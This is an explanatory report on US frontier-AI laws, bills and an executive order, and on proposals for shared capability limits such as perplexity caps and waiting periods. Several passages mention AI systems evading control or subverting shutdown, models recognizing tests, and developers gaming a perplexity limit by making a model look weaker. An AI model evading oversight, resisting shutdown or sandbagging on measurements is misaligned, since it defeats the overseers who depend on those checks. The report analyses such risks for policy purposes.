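Like the EU's AI Act, the laws of California and New York and a bill in the House of Representatives first sort models by training compute, but they then sort companies by how much they earn or spend. An executive order, a Senate draft and a proposed ban rely mainly on what a model can do.

| Measure | What it sorts | What decides the tier | Status |
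|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Models, then developers | Compute, then yearly revenue | In force since January 1, 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Models, then developers | Compute, then yearly revenue | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| FRONTIER Act | Models, then developers | Compute, then revenue and AI spending | House bill, sent to committee in July 2026 |
| Executive order of June 2, 2026 | Models | Classified tests of cyber capabilities | In effect, but voluntary for developers |
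| Senate draft | Models | "Most advanced" capabilities, not yet defined | Talks had stalled by late September 2026 |
| Sanders-Casar bill | Capabilities | Human-level performance or listed dangerous abilities | Not law |

ASLs and biosafety levels aren't mentioned in the texts of the two state laws, the FRONTIER Act or the order, or in the official summary of the Sanders-Casar bill. The Senate negotiators had published no text. Both state laws do refer to the wider practice that ASLs belong to, in a finding that major developers have already made safety frameworks "an industry best practice".

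### California and New York let companies choose their thresholds

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls it the first law of its kind in the country. Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, the year before.

*California SB 53* (2025), as reproduced in AGORA, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens exceeds the EU threshold but would need almost three times as much compute to exceed California's. The total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but not the computation used to answer questions.

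Any company that trains such a model, or starts to, is a "frontier developer". It must publish basic facts about each new frontier model, such as its intended uses, and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. It becomes a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. It must then also publish and follow a safety framework, and summarize its risk assessments for each new model. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, it must send the state a summary of any assessment of the risks from using its models internally.

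Under SB 53, the framework must describe the thresholds the company uses to decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, and these "may include multiple-tiered thresholds". A company could therefore use numbered levels like the ASLs, a single threshold for each danger, or a benchmark score. According to a California State Assembly analysis, the bill sets no particular standards for these disclosures and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. Nothing in SB 53 forbids a poor threshold, and the limit xAI set in 2025 might have been one, since it allowed a model to lie in just under half of the cases in a test.

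The law makes a company's own promises binding. A developer that publishes a threshold must act on it until it changes the framework, and must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. Making promises binding also gives companies a reason to promise less or use vague wording.

California's SB 53 defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The model must have given expert-level help with a CBRN weapon, committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control. Anthropic's 2023 policy set a much higher threshold of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Like that policy, SB 53 does not count information that is publicly available in a similar form from a source other than a foundation model.

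New York's law now closely resembles California's. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing on changes with the legislature, and signed those amendments on March 27, 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that one amendment changed the definition of a large developer from one based on compute to one based on revenue. The law has the same compute and revenue thresholds as California's, and the same clause on multiple tiers.

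New York's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* is stricter in a few places. Developers must report incidents within 72 hours. Large developers must register with a new office in the Department of Financial Services and help fund it. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Violations include a developer's failure to follow its own framework.

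Under both laws, the theft of a model's weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury, and the same is true of a loss of control. If spies copied a model but had not yet used it, the developer would not have to report the theft as a critical safety incident. NIH's draft rules, in contrast, would require laboratories to report even potential exposures at BSL-3 and BSL-4.

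Another gap is that a startup with billions of dollars from investors but no sales falls below the revenue threshold, so it is not a large developer, however capable its models are. The California legislature acknowledged part of this problem in SB 53, which says that smaller companies' models may become dangerous and require further legislation. Starting in January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the definitions.

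### Three sizes of developer in the FRONTIER Act

The most detailed federal scheme is the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925), which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced in the House with four colleagues on July 23, 2026. It keeps the 10^26 threshold for models and divides their developers into three tiers. It counts money over the previous 36 months and includes affiliates.

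| Tier | Who is in it | Duties it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained a frontier model or begun to | A public report on each new model it deploys (often called a model card); incident reports within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI development spending | A published risk framework, a yearly compliance audit, registration, regular reports on risks from internal use |
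| Very large frontier developer | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI development spending | Ongoing assessment by a licensed outside organization, with a report at least every six months |

The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan notes that the duties accumulate, so a very large developer must meet every duty in the table. Biosafety levels are also cumulative, with each level including the requirements of those below it. But the FRONTIER Act's tiers above the first depend on a company's finances, while a biosafety level depends on the biological agent and the work being done with it.

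Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican who cosponsored the bill, defended this choice in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, saying that the bill focuses on the few companies building the most powerful models and leaves startups alone. Money, like compute, is also easier to check than a model's abilities.

The federal and state thresholds would classify some companies differently. A startup that earned $100 million over three years and spent $2 billion on AI would be large under the FRONTIER Act but not in California. A software company that earns $600 million a year and spent $300 million training one frontier model would be large only in California.

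A company must pass both money tests to move up a tier, which creates a serious loophole. A laboratory that raised $20 billion, spent it all on training, and sold nothing would stay in the bottom tier because it had no revenue. Without a deployed model, it would not have to provide a model card either, so its main duty would be to report incidents. In their work on automated research, Anthropic and METR worry about exactly this kind of company, one that keeps a very capable model for its own research.

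The compute threshold has a similar weakness. The bill creates an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who may raise the thresholds for compute, revenue and spending but may not lower them. As algorithms improve, developers will be able to match a model at the threshold with less compute. The European Commission can designate such a model even if it falls below the European threshold, but the Under Secretary could not bring one into the American scheme.

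The bill defines incidents more broadly than the state laws do. It includes any unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights and any loss of control, whether or not someone is hurt. It also covers cyber weapons, in addition to the CBRN weapons in California's definition of catastrophic risk. Help with any of these weapons counts if it is "not publicly available", which is a lower bar than expert-level help.

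### Two kinds of outside check

Large developers would still write their own thresholds, but with less freedom than in California, because the Under Secretary would set minimum requirements for frameworks. Each year an independent auditor would check whether the company had substantially complied with its framework. As with the similar procedural review in Anthropic's 2024 policy, a company that faithfully followed a weak framework would pass.

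Very large developers would have to hire a government-licensed independent verification organization (IVO) to assess whether their framework and safeguards are good enough. The IVO could see unredacted records and speak to staff. It would send each report to the government and the company at the same time, so the company could not veto it. Within 14 days, the company would have to tell the IVO how it planned to respond to any recommendations, and the IVO would have seven more days to state whether the plan was adequate. The company would publish a redacted version of the report, and the Under Secretary could review any redactions that seemed excessive.

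The penalties of up to $1 million a day are mainly for failing to hire an IVO, give it access, respond to it or publish its findings. The text does not directly penalize a company for rejecting an IVO's advice, although the Under Secretary's rules could require some corrective action.

Under the FRONTIER Act, IVOs would judge a company against "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which the bill defines as enough protection to make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A very useful model could therefore pass with a risk that would disqualify a less useful one. An ASL standard instead sets a target for the safeguards themselves, such as stopping criminal groups from stealing the weights.

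The result could depend heavily on guesses. Suppose a model's benefits are worth $100 billion and a catastrophe would cost $5 trillion. The benefits outweigh the risk if the chance of catastrophe is below 2%. An IVO that estimated the chance at 1% would pass the model and one that estimated it at 3% would fail it, but no existing test can distinguish the two.

IVOs would also have mixed incentives. Each company would choose the IVO that assesses it, and the IVO would be immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe except for deaths or serious injuries caused by its willful misconduct. A careless IVO would mainly risk losing its license, which the Under Secretary would have to revoke if models the IVO verified proved inadequately protected, unless it had warned of the problem and the company had ignored it. Congress's audit office would report every year on whether IVOs were independent of the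 industry.

### Emergency orders

The FRONTIER Act would let the secretary of commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of any frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". This power would cover all three tiers, including the laboratory with no revenue. The act does not require a developer to stop when a model reaches a particular capability.

The secretary could issue a provisional order on a preliminary judgment, normally after giving the developer a chance to fix the problem. This order would last up to 45 days. A final order would need written findings and would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only with new findings. The developer could demand a hearing and could challenge a final order in federal court. At the hearing, the secretary would have to justify the order. Violations would cost up to $10 million a day, and a person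 who willfully broke an order could go to prison for up to ten years. An order would also apply to modified versions of the model and to later models trained substantially on its outputs, unless the order provided otherwise.

An order could allow a model to operate only with specified safeguards or security measures. This is the closest the bill comes to an ASL, but officials would choose the safeguards for one model during an emergency, so developers could not look them up in advance. Anthropic also acted on Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out a dangerous ability, and it seems doubtful that this alone would meet the bill's standard of a "present or impending" catastrophic risk.

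An IVO that found such a risk would have to tell the secretary within 72 hours. The bill would also limit the government's power by making these orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model on the grounds of imminent catastrophic risk.

### From the June draft to the July bill

Obernolte and Trahan had released a much broader discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, on June 4. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes it as focused mainly on model safety and workforce effects. The FRONTIER Act provides legislative text for one part of that draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*.

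The draft already provided for licensed verification organizations and penalties of $1 million per violation. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an existing body in the Commerce Department, would have licensed the organizations. The July bill gives that job to the new Under Secretary. Some in the industry called the draft's auditing aggressive, while a safety group told Roll Call that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

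The most important change may be to preemption, the power of federal law to override state law. In July 2025 the Senate had voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The June draft was more modest. It overrode only state laws aimed at the development of models, and its preemption would have ended after three years, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*. The July bill's preemption is narrower, covering only disclosure, outside auditing and incident reporting on catastrophic risk, but it has no end date.

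The sponsors' summary lists SB 53, RAISE and an Illinois law, SB 315, as laws the bill is meant to preempt. State attorneys general could still receive federal reports and sue developers under the federal law. The timing looks careless, because the preemption clause has no delayed start, while large developers would have a year to publish their federal frameworks. If the clause reaches existing state laws, as the sponsors intend, companies might have no legal duty to have a framework for up to a year.

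LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records that the bill went to the House committees on Energy and Commerce and on Science, Space, and Technology the day it was introduced, and lists no later action as of early September. Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends in January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

### An executive order based on secret tests

The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), Executive Order 14409, sorts models by their cyber capabilities. President Trump signed it on June 2. It directs several agencies to develop classified benchmarks of advanced cyber capabilities and to set a threshold above which a model is a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides whether a model qualifies after consulting other officials.

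Here the government both sets the threshold and does the testing, which no American law on frontier models yet provides for. Secrecy keeps developers from training a model to do well or badly on the tests, but outsiders can't judge whether the threshold is sensible or whether the agency applied it consistently. The tier also covers only hacking, so a model that could guide a novice through making a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking would not be a covered frontier model.

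The consequences of being covered are light because the order calls for a voluntary framework. A developer can ask whether its model is covered and give the government access for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure, get their own early access. Early access is meant to let defenders find and fix weaknesses before attackers can use the model. The White House also ruled out treating this part of the order as authority to require a license or approval before release.

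An earlier draft, from May, would have allowed up to 90 days of access, and some industry officials wanted 14 days, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Under that draft, developers could still have declined to take part.

Agencies had until August 1 to design the framework (Latham & Watkins, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework*, 2026), and it followed that month. Further voluntary agreements did not satisfy advocates of regulation. In a September 16 letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other groups welcomed companies' recent transparency commitments but objected that these reach "only as far as tech companies will allow them to". They asked for mandatory standards set by the government and mandatory independent audits.

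### The Senate draft

The senators who received that letter were already discussing something similar. Majority Leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill that would give developers a duty of care, a legal obligation to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), citing a Reuters report, explains that the government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and that the company could challenge the decision in federal court. The bill would also override state AI laws.

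A duty of care does not itself set tiers. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reports that the senators were considering letting the commerce secretary ask developers to prove they were taking reasonable steps. Which steps are reasonable would presumably depend on how dangerous the model is, so a company might cite its own thresholds and safeguards as evidence. The government would then decide whether those were good enough, whereas SB 53 leaves that decision to the company.

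The draft was meant to cover the most capable models, which Reuters associated with Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. The negotiators had not published a definition, and they disagreed about who should run the safety tests. The talks had stalled by September 29, and it was unclear whether the senators could even introduce a bill before the November election, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports that the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee released a separate framework for catastrophic AI risks in October.

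### A ban in place of stronger safeguards

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on September 3, 2026. The bill would permanently prohibit superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator had set safety rules, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. They had not released the full text at the time of the announcement, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026).

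Sanders and Casar's official summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, gives two definitions of superintelligence, and a system needs to meet only one. The first covers systems that match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The second covers systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing the US government.

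The first definition is broad. It covers systems that only match people, whereas "superintelligence" usually means systems far beyond human ability. Whether today's leading models already qualify depends on which tasks count and which humans they are compared with, and the summary specifies neither. Common Dreams reports that the bill would also prohibit programs that can subvert shutdown commands.

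The same evidence can lead to opposite results under ASLs and the Sanders-Casar bill. When OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra had reached the company's Critical threshold for cyberattacks, it added safeguards and released the model. Under the bill, a new cabinet-level agency would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to conduct unauthorized cyberattacks, and the destruction of any superintelligence. Developers could not make a prohibited system legal by improving its filters or the security of its weights.

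This approach still works if safeguards fail or a thief gets around them, because a stolen model cannot provide an ability it lacks. But removing an ability may be impractical if it has legitimate uses. A model that finds software flaws for engineers to fix can also find them for an attacker, and it is hard to see how a developer could remove only the second use. A prohibition also depends on tests as much as an ASL does, and a company facing closure would have an even stronger reason than Anthropic to conclude that its model was below the line.

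The penalties are the harshest in any of these measures. Companies would face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means forced dissolution, and individuals would face up to 20 years in prison. Sanders and Casar compare the prison terms to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. They also want the United States to seek international agreements and use export controls to stop superintelligence from being developed abroad.

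## Proposals to fix capability levels by law or agreement

Most laws and company frameworks on frontier AI leave each developer to write its own capability thresholds. Some researchers, advocates and company leaders want one set of levels or limits for all developers. Their proposals differ mainly in what moves a model to a higher level, and in whether that level requires stronger safeguards, a delay or a ban.

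### A shared version of the ASL scale

Less than a month after Anthropic published its levels, *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (Ee, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023) urged developers and policymakers to agree on those levels or an equivalent scale, and on the measures developers must take at each level.

That second part takes a lot of work in cybersecurity. The US standards agency, NIST, publishes a catalog of about 1,000 detailed security controls in 20 families. Ee and colleagues found nothing comparable for AI and wanted NIST or an industry body to write one. Without such a catalog, two companies could both claim to meet ASL-3 while doing quite different things.

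But a very detailed catalog could lead developers to adopt the same protections, which might then fail together. Ee and colleagues point to the Fukushima nuclear accident, in which one tsunami knocked out the external power lines, the emergency generators and several backup batteries. If every developer met a common level with the same kind of classifier, one jailbreak might work against all of them. A common scale would be safer if it fixed what the protections must achieve and let developers use different methods.

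### Aguirre's risk tiers and a model bill

In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, argues against building AI that combines autonomy, generality and intelligence. Autonomy means carrying out complex real-world tasks with little human oversight. Generality includes doing tasks the system was not specifically trained for. He defines intelligence as matching human experts at the tasks the system does best. He assigns risk tiers according to how many of these properties are strong.

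| Tier | Trigger | Before training | Before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-0 | None of the three is strong | Nothing | Nothing |
| RT-1 | One is strong | Nothing | Depends on risk and use |
| RT-2 | Two are strong | Registration with a national authority | An approved safety case and independent audits |
| RT-3 | All three are strong | Approval of a safety and security plan | A safety case that guarantees a limit on the risk of major harm, plus features such as a shutdown switch nobody can remove |
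| RT-4 | The model also exceeds 10^27 FLOP in training or 10^20 FLOP per second in use | Prohibited | Prohibited |

The ban in the top tier would last until countries agreed to raise the compute cap. The training limit is ten times the threshold in California's law. The limit on use corresponds to about 100,000 chips that each perform 10^15 operations a second.

Counting properties is simple, but it can put very different systems in one tier. A self-driving car may be strong only in autonomy, and a model that designs proteins may be strong only in intelligence. Both would be RT-1, although only the second might help someone make a weapon. The tier number would then be of little help to the authority, which would have to judge the risk of each case.

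The Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, published a model bill in 2024 with four levels of concern: low, medium, high and extremely high. A system's level would have depended partly on its training compute and on evidence of dangerous abilities. A new federal agency would have run a permit system for the higher levels and had emergency powers. Under both schemes, some developers would need a government's permission to begin training, which no American law on frontier models now requires.

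### OpenAI's proposal for common limits

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, proposed limits for the whole industry on November 30, 2026. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they write that AI should leave people in control, and that this is a reason both to keep building AI and to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

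Altman and Brockman set out two principles. First, developers should agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and these limits can rise as safety methods and human abilities improve. Second, a developer should have to show that its safeguards are sufficient before it passes each threshold. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Altman and Brockman argue that the rules must be shared so that cautious companies don't fall behind. They add that OpenAI's pause in September came "at a real competitive cost".

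Most of the mechanism comes from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. A week earlier, in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) had published OpenAI's scores on a measure called perplexity and proposed that developers use it to compare models. Developers would agree on a first limit, stated in perplexity and other measurements, and on a concrete advance in monitoring that must come before anyone crosses it. Then they would agree on the next limit.

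Pachocki's example of such an advance is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which check a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehavior. He expects current methods of checking alignment to work less well as models improve, and he expects models to get better at recognizing tests.

This proposal resembles Anthropic's 2023 promise to pause if its safeguards were not ready, except that every company would make the promise. The proposal also returns to a single scale for all dangers, whereas OpenAI's own framework rates biology, cybersecurity and self-improvement separately.

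### What perplexity measures

A language model reads text as tokens and gives a probability to each possible next token. Its loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss. Lower values of both mean better prediction.

Suppose a text has four tokens, and a model gives them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/2 and 1. The loss is (0.69 + 1.39 + 0.69 + 0) / 4, or about 0.69, and the perplexity is 2, which means the model is on average as uncertain as if it had two equally likely tokens to choose from. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" once log-perplexity, another name for the loss, falls to about 0.68 to 0.70 on OpenAI's measure, but he does not know which capabilities.

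Developers measure perplexity on the raw model, before the further training that turns it into an assistant. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) points out that perplexity has remained useful while many benchmarks have become obsolete. More efficient training can bring an equally good model under a compute threshold, but it does not change the model's perplexity.

Perplexity compares a model with a text rather than a person, though, so someone would still have to decide which score corresponds to an acceptable lead over human ability. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which score. That is a serious problem for a safety limit. A threshold for help with biological weapons is at least defined by the harm it is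 meant to prevent.

### Kaplan's reply and other objections

Anthropic's chief science officer responded on December 4 with the company's own loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool and wants to work on shared measures, but he argues that loss has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

One objection is that loss misses much of what makes models capable. It does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn, among other things, to write code and solve scientific problems. OpenAI's figures support this objection. GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss, but Lorica reports capability scores of 127 for GPT-4o and 149 for o3. Mowshowitz notes that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. A limit set in 2023 just beyond GPT-4's loss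 could therefore have allowed GPT-5.2.

The second objection follows from this. If developers can't improve the first stage of training, they have a stronger incentive to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own. A limit could then change how companies build powerful models without slowing those companies down as much as intended.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov tried to measure how much progress would continue under a limit. Among reasoning models with downloadable weights, capability at a fixed perplexity rose about 52% as fast as capability at the frontier of such models (95% confidence interval: 35% to 75%). If the same holds for the leading companies, a limit would slow progress by about half at most. Ivanov is unsure whether it does, especially if companies under a limit put all their effort into the later stages.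 Even so, halving the speed of progress would give safety researchers a good deal more time.

Companies could also game a limit on loss by making a model look worse than it is. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z. The model gives Z a probability of zero, so its perplexity is infinite on any text containing that letter, yet it could still be extremely capable. Auditors would catch that trick, but there are probably subtler ones. Larsen and colleagues suggest that auditors read the training code and data, and train the model a little further to bring out hidden abilities.

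Even honest companies may get scores that can't be compared. Davidmanheim (2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*) notes that Anthropic splits text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI does. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 1,000. If one divides the passage into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,500, their losses per token are 1.0 and 0.67, so the second looks much closer to the limit. Measuring loss per character on a shared set of texts would remove this difference, and Larsen and colleagues think a third party could easily assemble the texts.

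Progress that builds up under a limit is harder to deal with. Lorica reports Anthropic's concern that companies held below a limit could keep finding better ways to train models, and that capabilities could then jump when the limit rose or one company broke it. Larsen and colleagues share this worry and would also restrict research on training algorithms. They think reinforcement learning alone might already be enough to turn existing models into a superhuman AI researcher, which could then find its own way to build smarter systems.

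They still support the limit, even in its simple form, provided a reasonable third party judges compliance. Their case is persuasive as long as nobody treats perplexity as sufficient. The problems Pachocki himself listed include perplexity's lack of comparability and its failure to reflect later training, and he proposed limits based on "perplexity and other measurements". Kaplan's objections apply more to a limit on loss alone than to common limits in general.

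The lack of an enforcer is a larger gap. Constantin reports that OpenAI's post does not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Pachocki had been more definite in September, when he wanted auditors, governments or international bodies to enforce mandatory standards, according to Mink in *OpenAI’s chief scientist calls for an AI slowdown*. A limit that can rise may still hold for years, so the education researcher Stephen Downes goes too far when he dismisses the November proposal as a fancy way of saying there are no limits (2026, in *People must remain in control of the future*). But such a limit holds only if the companies that want to cross it cannot raise it themselves.

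### Amodei's speed limit

Also on November 30, Amodei published an outline for legislation with five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators working inside companies, speed limits, and pacing the frontier. The speed limits are meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems without people. A company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger new model to help build the next one. The government could also block risky training.

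A waiting period limits how quickly a company can move from one model to the next, but does not cap a model's capabilities. Suppose a company produces a new generation every 120 days with help from the previous one. A 60-day wait would stretch the cycle to 180 days if all work stopped during the wait. The real delay would be shorter, since staff could continue working with older models. A regulator can count days much more easily than measure uplift, but the law would still have to define "much stronger", and companies could dispute that definition as they now dispute thresholds.

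Landymore (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that Anthropic adopted a shorter wait of 14 days for itself. It also delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of the weights. As in its 2026 policy, Anthropic does less alone than it recommends for the whole industry.

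Amodei rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. However, he wants the United States to seek coordination with China on safety. A law may become more likely in January, when Democrats take control of both houses of Congress, but Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, writes that the White House may be unreceptive.

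### Tiers for biological models and data

AI models trained on DNA or protein sequences instead of ordinary language can be dangerous at a much smaller scale than general-purpose models, so the usual compute thresholds are too high for them. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, therefore set a lower threshold for these models. It required companies to report general models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but models trained mainly on biological sequences had to be reported above 10^23, a thousand times lower.

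Compute is still a poor indicator of what such a model can do. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) calls for capability thresholds that trigger proportionate responsibilities. It describes a hierarchy of abilities that starts with predicting a molecule's structure or function, followed by improving an existing sequence, designing a working protein, and generating a gene or a whole genome. The last two abilities are constructing a viable organism and constructing one with hazardous properties.

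Researchers have used the models Evo and Evo 2 to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 of the viruses worked in laboratory tests. No published study reports making and testing a new human pathogen designed by AI. A tier that began with any AI-designed virus would therefore cover existing research, some of it useful for medicine, but limiting the tier to hazardous organisms might mean the warning comes too late.

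The risk from a model depends partly on who uses it. Chan and colleagues cite a study in which novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate on computer-based biology tasks as novices with only the internet. In a separate trial with 153 participants, access to models did not significantly improve novices' ability to complete laboratory tasks. Chan and colleagues want evaluators to report uplift separately for different groups of users. A tier that accounted for the user's skills and equipment would be closer to a biosafety level, which depends on the work as well as the organism.

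Enforcing such tiers would be difficult because many AI-enabled biological tools are already public. Chan and colleagues cite a survey that counted 1,107 of them in 76 countries. Of the tools it classed as potentially dangerous after a detailed assessment, 61.5% were fully open-source. Limiting access to verified researchers would not remove copies people have already downloaded.

Another approach is to control data. In 2026 biosecurity researchers proposed Biosecurity Data Levels, modeled on the laboratory levels. Limits on access to pathogen data would be stricter the more the data could add to a model's dangerous abilities, and most biological data would stay open.

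Evo 2 shows why a developer's own precautions may not be enough. Its developers left viruses that infect humans out of the training data. Other researchers then trained the model further on data from 110 such viruses, which gave it a modest ability to identify variants of SARS-CoV-2 that evade immunity. Restricting access to that data would have made this harder. Because much of the existing data is public, data levels could be most useful for new experimental results, such as measurements of which mutations help a virus escape antibodies. Vaccine designers need the same results, so a data level would have to give them access.

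### Common levels or company-defined ones

The best argument for common levels is that they would bind every competitor. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause partly because careless rivals might keep developing AI while it paused, and a limit on everyone would remove much of that excuse. Common levels would also make it easier to compare models from different companies. Today, the same model could be above OpenAI's threshold for biological weapons and below Anthropic's. And a regulator can punish a breach much more easily if the company did not write the rule.

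Companies know their models best and can correct their own levels faster than a law or agreement can be changed. Their mistakes also do limited damage, whereas a bad common threshold can distort the whole industry. A perplexity limit, for example, might push every developer toward reinforcement learning. But a company that can correct its threshold can also relax it when meeting it becomes expensive.

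An agreement among companies would not remove that conflict of interest. Each company would prefer a measure that put its own models further from the limit, and all might prefer a first limit above the models they were about to release. The choice of tokens alone could shift a company's position considerably. Governments or independent bodies should therefore set the common limits and decide when to raise them, using several measures so that gaming one is not enough. Companies could still choose their own safeguards, provided outsiders test whether they work. Developers in other countries would also have to take part, or competition would soon push the companies bound by the limit to abandon it.
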